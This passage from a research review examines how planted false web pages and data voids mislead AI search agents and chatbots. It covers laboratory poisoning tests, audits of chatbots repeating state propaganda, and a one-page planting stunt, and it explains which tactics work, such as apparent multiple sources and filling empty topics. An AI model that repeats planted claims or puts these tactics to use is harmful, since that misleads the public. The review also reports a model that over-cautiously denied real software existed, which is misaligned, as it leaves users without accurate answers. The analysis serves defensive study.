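With one false document added, each of these models got at least 65% fewer answers right. On AVeriTeC, about 66 plain false statements per claim did comparable damage to the simple checker, which ran on a much weaker model. The tasks here are harder in a way that helps a false document mislead the model, because finding the right supplier takes several records and some reasoning, while the model can read the wrong answer directly. Similarly, a reader of the Dunmere pages has to infer from a list of visiting hours that the hospital is open, but can read outright on the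 false pages that it closed.

Further tests of GPT-5.4 in *DRNOISE* support this explanation. When the researchers replaced some of the indirect records with a report that stated the true answer directly, accuracy on the polluted collection rose from 12% to 63%. (The 12% comes from one run, while the 15.7% in the table averages three runs.) When they skipped retrieval and gave the model all the relevant records along with the false document, its accuracy was 91%. GPT-5.4 could therefore usually work out that the document was wrong, but it seldom collected enough evidence to do so. It retrieved at least one accurate record in every task, yet the false document cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5.

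In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, GPT-5 made about 6.5 tool calls per question with or without the false article, so the conflict between that article and the accurate ones did not lead it to search more. It also remained confident in its wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% on the clean results and 93% on the polluted ones. That comparison used a small sample of questions from one of the four worlds, so it shows that the questions were answerable but is weak evidence of how much better people are.

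*The Facade of Truth* (2026) is closer to fact-checking than tests that use invented worlds or business records. It used real misinformation, in the form of 250 false claims that GPT-4.1 could correctly identify as false. Fabricated evidence made models more inclined to accept the claims, so a model's existing ability to identify a claim as false is only partial protection.

### Planted pages among real search results

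In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most closely resembled live search. They saved real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the top ten with planted pages recommending a particular product or service. They then counted how often each of thirteen models recommended that product or service.

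Across all the kinds of manipulation tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the planted recommendation, GPT-5.4-mini made it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash made it in 31.4%. These averages include tricks such as hidden text, which rarely worked. The condition most like flooding used three planted pages that appeared to come from independent sources. It succeeded 25% of the time on average. The rate was 52% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73% with Gemini 3 Flash, but it never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

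In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing the same source two or three times made almost no difference. This agrees with Metales and colleagues' finding that copies from one outlet persuade models less than copies from several, and it means that a flood gains more from appearing under several names than from repetition on one site. The position of the three pages within the top ten had no clear effect, so the sharp drops in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, which tested the false article only in first place, may not depend on that position.

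Of the two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noticed that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the others, while GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, which suggests that it relied on knowledge from its training. Relying on that knowledge works for established products but not for new ones. When Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for AI agents and planted three pages recommending one that did not exist, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fake add-on in all ten. But with clean search results, it also failed to give a useful answer in all ten cases, and in eight it denied that the real software or its add-ons existed. A fact-checker that behaved this way would resist the Dunmere story but might also reject an accurate report of a hospital closure.

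### What these tests leave out

All of these experiments made the false documents available to the checker. Most added them directly to a closed collection, Shah and Ozgur always ranked their article first, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages would appear in the results. On the live web, a search engine first has to index a page and may then filter it out as spam or rank it below the first ten results. The experiments therefore estimate how often a verdict changes once false pages are available to retrieve. If a flood reached the results for one claim in ten and reversed 40% of those verdicts, it would reverse 4% of all verdicts.

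The dose percentages don't carry over to the web either. Eight false statements had a large effect on AVeriTeC because few of the other 823 items addressed the claim so directly. Eight false pages would be a tiny share of the coverage of a major news story, but in Dunmere they would outnumber the accurate pages.

Most of the fact-checking experiments also ignored who published the evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems use the source, publisher and date to judge credibility, but their own test varied only the text. *DRNOISE* gives some idea of how much such details could help. When the false claim came from a trade publication, GPT-5.4 adopted it on 84% of the tasks it had solved on clean evidence. The figure fell to 54% when the claim came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, but was 83% when it was presented as an official audit report.

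Results for GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, predict little about how other models would perform. In Chen and colleagues' test, results ranged from 0% to 73% depending on the model. None of these experiments included the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5.

Other features of the tests make pollution look less harmful than it might be. InFact was almost as accurate on AVeriTeC's claims without any retrieved evidence, and a model that learned the right answer in training can use it to reject a false page. It would have no such answer for last month's news. The clean evidence was also unusually good, because the stored pages included the ones that annotators had used to reach the correct verdict. Some researchers test worse conditions. *MIRAGE* (2026), for example, includes a setting in which polluted evidence entirely replaces the clean evidence.

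The doses on AVeriTeC were also far below the 90% pool share in Dunmere. But at a dose of 8%, false statements already filled between 61% and 83% of the places, so a larger flood could fill few more. It would do further harm mainly by displacing the last accurate passage, which might have led the checker to answer "conflicting evidence".

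## How often deployed chatbots and search engines repeat planted claims

Unlike the laboratory tests, audits of deployed products start from claims already spread online. An auditor asks a chatbot or search engine about a claim and reads the answer, so the result also reflects spam filters, site rankings and safety training. An audit of the Dunmere story, which falsely claimed that a hospital had closed, might ask six chatbots why it closed and count how many give a reason.

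Auditors have published widely differing rates, in large part because some counted false answers and others counted links to state media.

### Ten chatbots in 2025

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots did so 33% of the time, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports that NewsGuard had identified 207 false claims on the network's sites, including one about American biological weapons laboratories.

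The network copies its material, so the same claims were also on Telegram and in Russian state media, and a chatbot could have picked them up there. The 33% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the repetition the network caused. Studies of causes, such as those in the Harvard Misinformation Review and by the Global Disinformation Index, address that question.

NewsGuard's regular audit covers false claims in the news generally. In August 2025, the ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). They also debunked the claims more often, with that rate rising from 51% to 65%. Both rates rose because the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

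Whether this counts as progress depends on what a refusal is worth. NewsGuard also reports a broader failure rate that treats refusing as failing, and this fell from 49% to 35%. Leaving refusals out altogether gives a third result. Of the questions they did answer, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 26% of cases in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Roughly half of the rise from 18% to 35% would therefore have happened if the chatbots had simply begun to answer everything at their old error rate. (This assumes that the questions they used to decline were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful.)

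Refusing to answer questions about the Dunmere hospital would avoid repeating the false story, but it would not help a parent who needs to know whether the emergency room is open.

### Links to state media

Other audits have counted the sources that chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five topics connected with the war in Ukraine. Each topic had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded support for a fixed opinion. On refugees, for example, the neutral question was how European states support them, and the malicious one was a request for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. The researchers used new accounts to ask all fifteen questions in five languages, which produced 300 answers.

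Eighteen percent of the answers cited at least one source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, meaning an official channel, a state-controlled outlet such as RT, or a site with a concealed link to the state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in all the answers led to the Pravda network.

ChatGPT also cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted when asked the same question in Italian, Spanish and German. A filter that blocks RT's own web address would miss this copy.

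The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, reported a much higher rate. In October and November 2025 its researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ending each with the instruction "Cite your sources". FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) found state-aligned media in 57% of the answers.

The overall rate depends heavily on which outlets count as "state-aligned". FDD's regional experts classified every outlet by hand and included Al Jazeera, which gets most of its money from the government of Qatar. The chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time. If this figure and the overall rate have the same base, only about 5% of the answers cited another state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera. Counting Al Jazeera as an ordinary news organisation would lower the overall rate.

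FDD's results for Ukraine are more informative about flooding. The chatbots cited the Pravda network or the Russian agency TASS for 20% of the neutral questions about the war. Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, although the researchers found no Pravda page among the first 100 Google results for the same question. These results are hard to reconcile with the two links that ISD found at about the same time. FDD instructed the chatbots to cite sources, which may have produced more links, and the two groups asked different questions.

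The largest audit so far comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Over ten weeks, its researchers asked Claude, Gemini, Google AI and OpenAI's search service 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English about Latvia's October 2026 election, and collected 18,263 answers. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article summarising the audit by Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks propaganda, reports that at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian.

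This category is also broad. The most-cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. When they counted only sources that a hostile state owns outright, the rates fell to 17.8%, 6.6% and 1.4%.

ISD found that language made little difference, but it did not test Russian. A similar study of Sweden's election suggests that the problem is specific to Russian and does not affect minority languages in general. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of answers in Russian, under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali, and 0.1% of those in Swedish.

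The Pravda network supplied 1% of the links to hostile sources in the Latvian study, a small share for an operation that has published fifteen million articles. The chatbots relied far more on Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and other openly Russian institutions. The network could still influence answers that don't cite it, through training data or through respectable sites that repeat its stories, and counting links would not detect this influence.

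Product rankings change from one audit to the next. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its answers in Russian about Latvia, the highest rate of the four products, while OpenAI's search service had the lowest, 16.8%. A year earlier, ISD had found that ChatGPT cited Russian state sources most and Gemini least. Gemini was also the most neutral of five chatbots in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a small newsroom test with four provocative questions in Latvian and Russian. Some of the difference must come from the questions, but the products also change. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian agency RIA Novosti.

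### Chatbots, AI summaries and search results

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used the same questions to test chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. The comparison helps put chatbot failure rates in context, because someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a rumour will probably type it into a search engine, which may return the same false pages.

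NewsGuard supplied fifteen false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for instance, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for the damage. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

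NewsGuard manually entered these 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. It also collected the AI summaries from all but Yandex, which rarely showed one.

NPR's staff then checked whether each AI answer opened with a direct and accurate reply, accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They classed answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

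In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, six chatbots each answered 30 questions and debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. The other answers, about 45 of 180, were muddled or failed to do so. All six chatbots corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery.

Some chatbots also looked for the source of a claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to originate with Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In experiments on whether newer models discount copied reports, the models were told how the reports were related, whereas ChatGPT had to work this out from the web. This single answer doesn't show how reliably ChatGPT can do so.

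Meta AI gave a worse answer about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had reported no such thing. Somebody had made a video in the magazine's name, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunks because they did not open with an accurate reply.

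To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often.

The test was lenient on search engines, which passed if at least one relevant result on the first page did not repeat the falsehood. General background counted as relevant, so for Dunmere, an old article about the hospital would be enough, even below nine reports of its closure. Someone who read only the top few links would often do worse than NPR's figures imply, which makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. However, the search engines included Yandex, which had returned the false story far more often than Google or Bing in the 2022 searches for "ukraine biolabs". If Yandex also did badly here, it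 would have raised the search engines' average failure rate.

NPR checked the links against several databases of state-controlled and state-aligned sites, and found that AI answers mostly cited them at about the same rate as search engines listed them. The chatbots therefore did not get their advantage by avoiding state media, but may have been better at evaluating the pages they retrieved. Bad sources can still matter, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

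Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the false narratives, Bing's AI summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing showed one for fewer than half, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 summaries. NPR did not test why summaries did worse than chatbots. One possible reason is that a summary has to appear almost immediately, which leaves less time to search again or compare sources.

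### The companies' objections

Google's spokesperson noted that its products did well but disagreed with the method. Google said many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and did not reflect normal use. DuckDuckGo made similar criticisms and added that it continuously fixes answers that users flag.

The first objection has some merit. NPR's category of muddled answers ranges from a debunk with a clumsy opening to a false story with a caveat at the end, and the overall debunk rate counts them all the same way. But the comparison with search engines excluded muddled answers, so the objection doesn't affect it much.

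Google is also right that few people ask about these stories, so the failure of a quarter of answers in this test does not mean that a quarter of all chatbot answers about the news are false. But the people who ask about a planted claim are mostly those who have already come across it, and whoever planted the Dunmere story would care about the answers those people get, even if there are few of them.

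Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Grounding protects against a model making things up but not against flooding, because an accurate summary of eight false pages is still false. The questions that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce a summary, and Google has updated some of its answers. These fixes help people who ask the same questions, but they don't address new planted stories.

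### Why the rates differ

A month after the NPR test, NewsGuard published *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to false claims that favour China. It reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time, and seven Chinese ones 53%. The Western figure is close to NPR's. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who has audited some of the same products with similar claims, also found failure rates in this range. The other audits in the table have little in common.

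| Audit | Questions | Products | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 on the war in Ukraine, in five languages | 4 chatbots | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
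| FDD, March 2026 | About 180 on three conflicts | 3 chatbots | Citing state-aligned media, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 on 15 false narratives | 6 chatbots | Giving a muddled or false answer | about 25% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | False claims that favour China | 10 Western and 7 Chinese chatbots | Failing to debunk the claim, including by refusing | 24% and 53% |
| Propastop on the NATO centre's study, November 2026 | 54 on Latvia's election, in three languages | 4 AI applications | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4% in Latvian |

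The claims, the products and the treatment of refusals all changed between measurements, so the drop from 33% to 24% in the last column does not show that chatbots improved.

The wording of the questions can double the measured rate. In ISD's test of four chatbots, malicious questions drew Russian state sources 24% of the time and neutral ones 11%, so an auditor could have reported either figure for the same month. Neither can be treated as the true rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how users word such questions. People who have heard the Dunmere rumour, for example, may well ask why the hospital closed, while others will ask about its visiting hours.

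A chatbot can also cite a source without repeating false claims from it. Factual answers in the Latvian study were mostly accurate, even when the source was Russian. Claude used Russia's Central Election Commission to describe how Latvian elections work. This was a strange choice, since Latvia publishes the same information, but the description need not be wrong. A chatbot may link to a story while debunking it. In one of FDD's examples, ChatGPT gave a more cautious figure than the two articles it cited, stating that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza when their headlines gave 70% and 81%.

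Still, links matter to readers who follow them. In the Latvian study, only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. Answers that don't link to such outlets can also be inaccurate. According to research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources listed.

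Refusals explain most of the gap between the Chinese and Western chatbots. Lin and Blachez found that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The gap would be much smaller if only repeated falsehoods counted, as in NewsGuard's 35% figure. With the same answers, a censored chatbot can therefore look twice as bad as its competitors in an audit that counts refusals as failures and similar to them in one that doesn't.

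NewsGuard and NPR asked only about claims that NewsGuard had already found to be false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the model that best resisted planted pages also denied the existence of real software. Adding fifteen true but surprising reports would show whether a chatbot can distinguish true claims from false ones.

The choice of claims may also make the chatbots look better than they would on an obscure subject. Reporters cover a story about a shelled monastery, and a chatbot can find their coverage. It could not find similar coverage of the Dunmere hospital, because no reporter has written that the hospital is still open.

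None of these audits recorded everything the products retrieved. An auditor can see the answer and its links but not the pages the model retrieved but did not use, so nobody can calculate the exposure share. A chatbot may give a false answer after retrieving several false pages, one, or none.

### An Estonian test without web search

The state-run Institute of the Estonian Language tests AI models without web search. It asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, covering 14 propaganda narratives. The questions were neutral, biased or manipulative. Each answer received a score from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. Anthropic's Claude models came first, and the French company Mistral's models were in the bottom third.

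Since the models could not search, these scores measure what they absorbed in training and how easily a question can lead them, but not what happens when a search returns false pages. The headline of Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) overstates the result. The institute judged all four Mistral models likely to use propaganda in their answers to its questions, which is not evidence that they are spreading it to the public.

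The judge, Opus 4.5, was also a Claude model. A model may prefer answers that resemble its own, so the judge's bias may have contributed to the Claude models' win. Experts from Propastop validated the scoring, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

The Institute of the Estonian Language's leaderboard for language models, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, includes propaganda resistance as one of six tests. The institute publishes its data, so anyone can check the results. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of whichever tests it has taken. Because the other tests cover subjects such as Estonian idioms and trivia, a high overall rank is weak evidence that a model resists propaganda.

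### Auditors with something to sell

NewsGuard produced or helped produce four of the audits in the table. It also has customers in the industry, and its data help fine-tune AI models and provide guardrails for them, according to its own announcement. NewsGuard benefits when chatbots do badly, because the result advertises its product. But if a chatbot's developer licenses NewsGuard's list of false claims and NewsGuard draws its questions from that list, the chatbot may pass without being any better at handling claims that aren't on it.

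NPR's own staff judged the answers, which removes part of the problem. But NewsGuard still chose the narratives, wrote the fact-checks used as the answer key and questioned the chatbots. The auditors who counted links have no such product to sell, though FDD advocates policies, and its decision about Al Jazeera is consistent with them.

### One page about hot dogs

All of these audits used claims that states or their supporters had spread widely. In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain instead planted a claim with a single page. He spent twenty minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota as evidence.

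Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating Germain's false claim to be a hot dog eating champion, while Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain did not use a network of sites or copies of the claim.

He needed only one page because the subject was a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line. If nobody else has ranked journalists by hot dogs, one page brings the pool share to 100%, and another forty-four could not raise it.

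This was a single trial, and it was easy because a person's own website is normally a reasonable source of facts about that person and the claim was too trivial for anyone to contradict. A stranger's page about a hospital would have neither advantage. Still, the trial confirms outside the laboratory that one false document can be enough to mislead a system, as it often was for GPT-5.4 in *DRNOISE*.

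The Dunmere case falls somewhere between the hot dog and monastery cases. Five accurate pages exist, but none directly contradicts the claim that the hospital closed. The first false page might be enough to mislead a chatbot that searches once for "Dunmere hospital closed". The other forty-four would matter more if the chatbot searched again or looked for a second source. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash accepted a claim about twice as often when it had three apparent sources as when it had one.

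## Whether flooding, missing coverage or training data explains the errors

Thomas Germain misled ChatGPT and Gemini with one page, while the Pravda network has published about fifteen million articles. If one page is enough to mislead a chatbot, the network's volume may add little. Audits can't show whether it does, because they count false answers without identifying what caused them.

Researchers have proposed three causes. Flooding may crowd out or outweigh accurate pages. Reliable publishers may have written nothing about the claim, so a search returns whatever else exists. Or the model may have learned the claim, or a general slant, from its training data. The table shows how the number of errors should change if each cause acted alone.

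| Cause | Somebody adds more false pages | Somebody adds accurate pages | The user switches search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Errors rise with the number of pages | Errors fall, until the flood grows again | Errors mostly stop |
| Missing coverage | Little changes after the first page | Errors fall sharply | Errors mostly stop |
| Training data | Nothing changes until the next model | Little changes | Errors continue |

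The causes can combine. Dunmere has forty-five false pages about the hospital's closure and no accurate page that directly denies it, so a wrong answer about the hospital could come from flooding, missing coverage or both. Training data is an unlikely cause because the story is too recent.

### Data voids

The idea of a data void comes from a 2019 report by Golebiewski and boyd about search engines. They described subjects on which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic", in words that Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, quotes. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, summarise the five kinds of void in that report:

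- After a sudden event, people start searching before reporters have published anything reliable.
- Somebody coins a new term, such as "crisis actors", and at first only its promoters write about it.
- Reliable publishers stop using an old term while people still search for it.
- Two phrases for one subject lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018.
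- Few reliable pages address a loaded question in its own terms, so a search for it returns mostly pages by people who share its premise.

A void can therefore depend on the query as well as the subject. Searching for "Dunmere hospital visiting hours" leads to an accurate page, while searching for "Dunmere hospital closed" leads to the false ones.

Guerra and colleagues also tested how much false material it takes to fill a gap in coverage. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that all the small aircraft at an air show were painted red, and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Fifteen of the pages never appeared, probably because search engines had not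 found them. The other 41 appeared in 42% of the answers about their claims.

Sceptical questions reduced the rate only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. They made the chatbots more likely to add a warning, but 73% of all answers that used or cited a planted page had no warning.

The experiment shows that errors can occur without flooding. It couldn't test the effect of volume, because no claim had more than one page. Most answers left the page out even when a search engine had probably found it, so more pages could have greatly increased the share of answers that included the claim. In a test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to accept a planted recommendation when it appeared to come from more sources.

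Guerra and colleagues did not compare voids with well-covered subjects either, apart from one invented claim attached to a heavily covered news story. The page about that claim appeared in one of nine answers. This is what we would expect if missing coverage explains the errors, but a single claim is very weak evidence.

### The dispute over grooming

In April 2025, a month after NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged the audit's conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put thirteen questions about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, five repeated narrow details from Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The researchers asked each chatbot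 every question eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern, for 416 answers in all.

Only 21 answers (5%) endorsed the false claim, far below NewsGuard's 33%. Alyukov and colleagues attribute part of the gap to NewsGuard's method. They say NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, did not publish the full set, and did not separate claims the chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation.

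Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four used the link to support the false claim, and ten presented the site as one side in conflicting reports. Most of the rest described the claim as unverified or connected it with disinformation.

All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have turned up in answers to every type of question. They concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because nothing better was available.

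That conclusion doesn't follow, because a successful flood would produce the same pattern. Suppose somebody publishes forty-five false pages about Dunmere, a subject with five accurate pages, and forty-five about a war with 5,000 accurate pages. If a ranker draws eight pages at random on each subject, about seven of the Dunmere results will be false, while the chance of getting any false page about the war is about 7%. Both floods are the same size, but an auditor would find the planted pages almost only on the narrow subject. To learn whether volume matters, the auditor would need to compare narrow subjects that have many planted pages with narrow subjects that have few.

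The sample is also effectively smaller than 416 answers, since the chatbots usually responded the same way each time a question was repeated. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) lists the citations by question. They came from only five of the 52 combinations of question and chatbot, four with Copilot and one with Grok-2. Ten of the thirteen questions were narrow, so even if narrowness made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance that all five combinations involved narrow questions. The researchers' analysis found a statistically significant link between citations and the questions modelled on Pravda stories, but it overstated the evidence if it counted every repeat as a separate test.

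Besides, the argument concerns citations, and 17 of the 21 false endorsements across the four chatbots had no Pravda link. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. The 17 endorsements could have come from other websites, from training or from the model's invention. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots endorsed the same claims and none made up web addresses, but they did not test this.

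They also acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids. They doubt that Pravda does, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, and an operator looking for voids would be more selective. But an operator whose software publishes 18,000 articles a day doesn't need to be selective, because some of the articles will land in voids and the rest take almost no effort to produce.

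### Invented events

Some voids exist because somebody made up the event. In January 2025, after a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported that it had killed a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. According to Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, several chatbots repeated the story as fact. No newspaper had covered Hansen's death before the story appeared, because he did not exist, so it makes little sense to treat the invention and the missing coverage as competing explanations for the chatbots' error.

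Sadeghi argues that the main problem is how widely a false story has spread, regardless of which sites carry it. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian claims from other propaganda sites. This shows that removing one network doesn't remove its stories. It is weaker evidence that the volume of coverage caused the chatbots to repeat them, since one remaining site might have been enough.

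The two sides partly agree. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames missing coverage, and Maristany de las Casas describes LLM grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. Some of the dispute is about the word "grooming". Alyukov and colleagues use it mainly for getting false claims into training data. NewsGuard wrote that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), although Meduza's headline refers to training data. Deliberately filling a void with false pages is therefore grooming in NewsGuard's sense, but Alyukov and colleagues could count the result as evidence for data voids.

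### Claims with no mainstream coverage

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at data voids, using questions built from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about false or contested claims.

Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that attributed the claim to a Russian source or warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and about 34% of Mistral's.

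One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russia's defence ministry had announced that it had, but GDI treats the announcement as false. Mistral's eight answers were of four kinds, ranging from saying there was no evidence for the claim to stating that Russia held the village.

Claude attributed the claim to the ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. A checker should treat copies of one announcement this way. GDI counted this answer as repeating the claim, even though a reader would have learned from it how weak the evidence was, so the 70% figure is a poor measure of error.

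The study confirms that chatbots often repeat claims found only on unreliable sites, but it can't show that missing coverage is the reason, because it has no comparable figure for well-covered claims. The number of claims may also be small. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, each model's 128 answers covered only sixteen claims. Greene and Shapiro, in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier audits for relying on so few questions and for not explaining how they wrote them.

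In a small test, GDI also found that blocking known Russian sites did not measurably change how often Claude agreed with the claims. If a larger test gave the same result, the blocked sites could not be the main cause of the agreement, and the claims would have to reach Claude some other way.

If missing coverage were the main cause of the errors, chatbots should do worst in languages with few publishers. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. But in the more recent audit of Sweden's election, hostile sources were far more common in answers in Russian than in Swedish or Somali. Russian has far more publishers than Somali but also far more state propaganda, so the amount of hostile material seems to have mattered more there than a general shortage of text.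 The comparison isn't conclusive, since Swedish newspapers cover a Swedish election closely and the earlier tests may have used more obscure subjects.

### People who look up false stories

Data voids mislead people too. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in the United States. In the first, 3,006 people judged recent news articles that six professional fact-checkers also rated. Encouraging some of the participants to search online before deciding made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true.

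In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Searching raised belief in false articles by 7.1 points. Of the people who had correctly called an article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same articles three to six months later, searching still raised belief by 6.6 points, which suggests that slow reporting alone does not explain the effect. Searching also raised belief by 6.7 points for articles about COVID-19 in June 2020, when hardly any subject had more coverage. A void can therefore surround one claim within a heavily covered subject, because most false stories never get a fact-check and reporters who cover the subject may never mention the claim.

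In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. Searching raised belief mainly among people who got lower-quality results. This fits the data void explanation, but the researchers did not assign the results at random, and people who got poor results may have searched differently.

Aslett and colleagues attribute poor results partly to data voids and partly to low-quality sites that reuse one another's stories, which makes a story look corroborated. Their experiments can't separate the two causes. In Dunmere, someone who searches for the rumour finds no denial and eight apparent confirmations, and either the lack of a denial or the confirmations could persuade them.

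Chatbots may be safer than search engines for this purpose. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford describes a follow-up study from the same laboratory that compared Google with Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. In data voids, both increased belief in false stories, but Perplexity's effect was much smaller. Among people who used it effectively, the increase almost disappeared. That last result may overstate the chatbot's benefit, because people who use a tool well may also be better at judging news.

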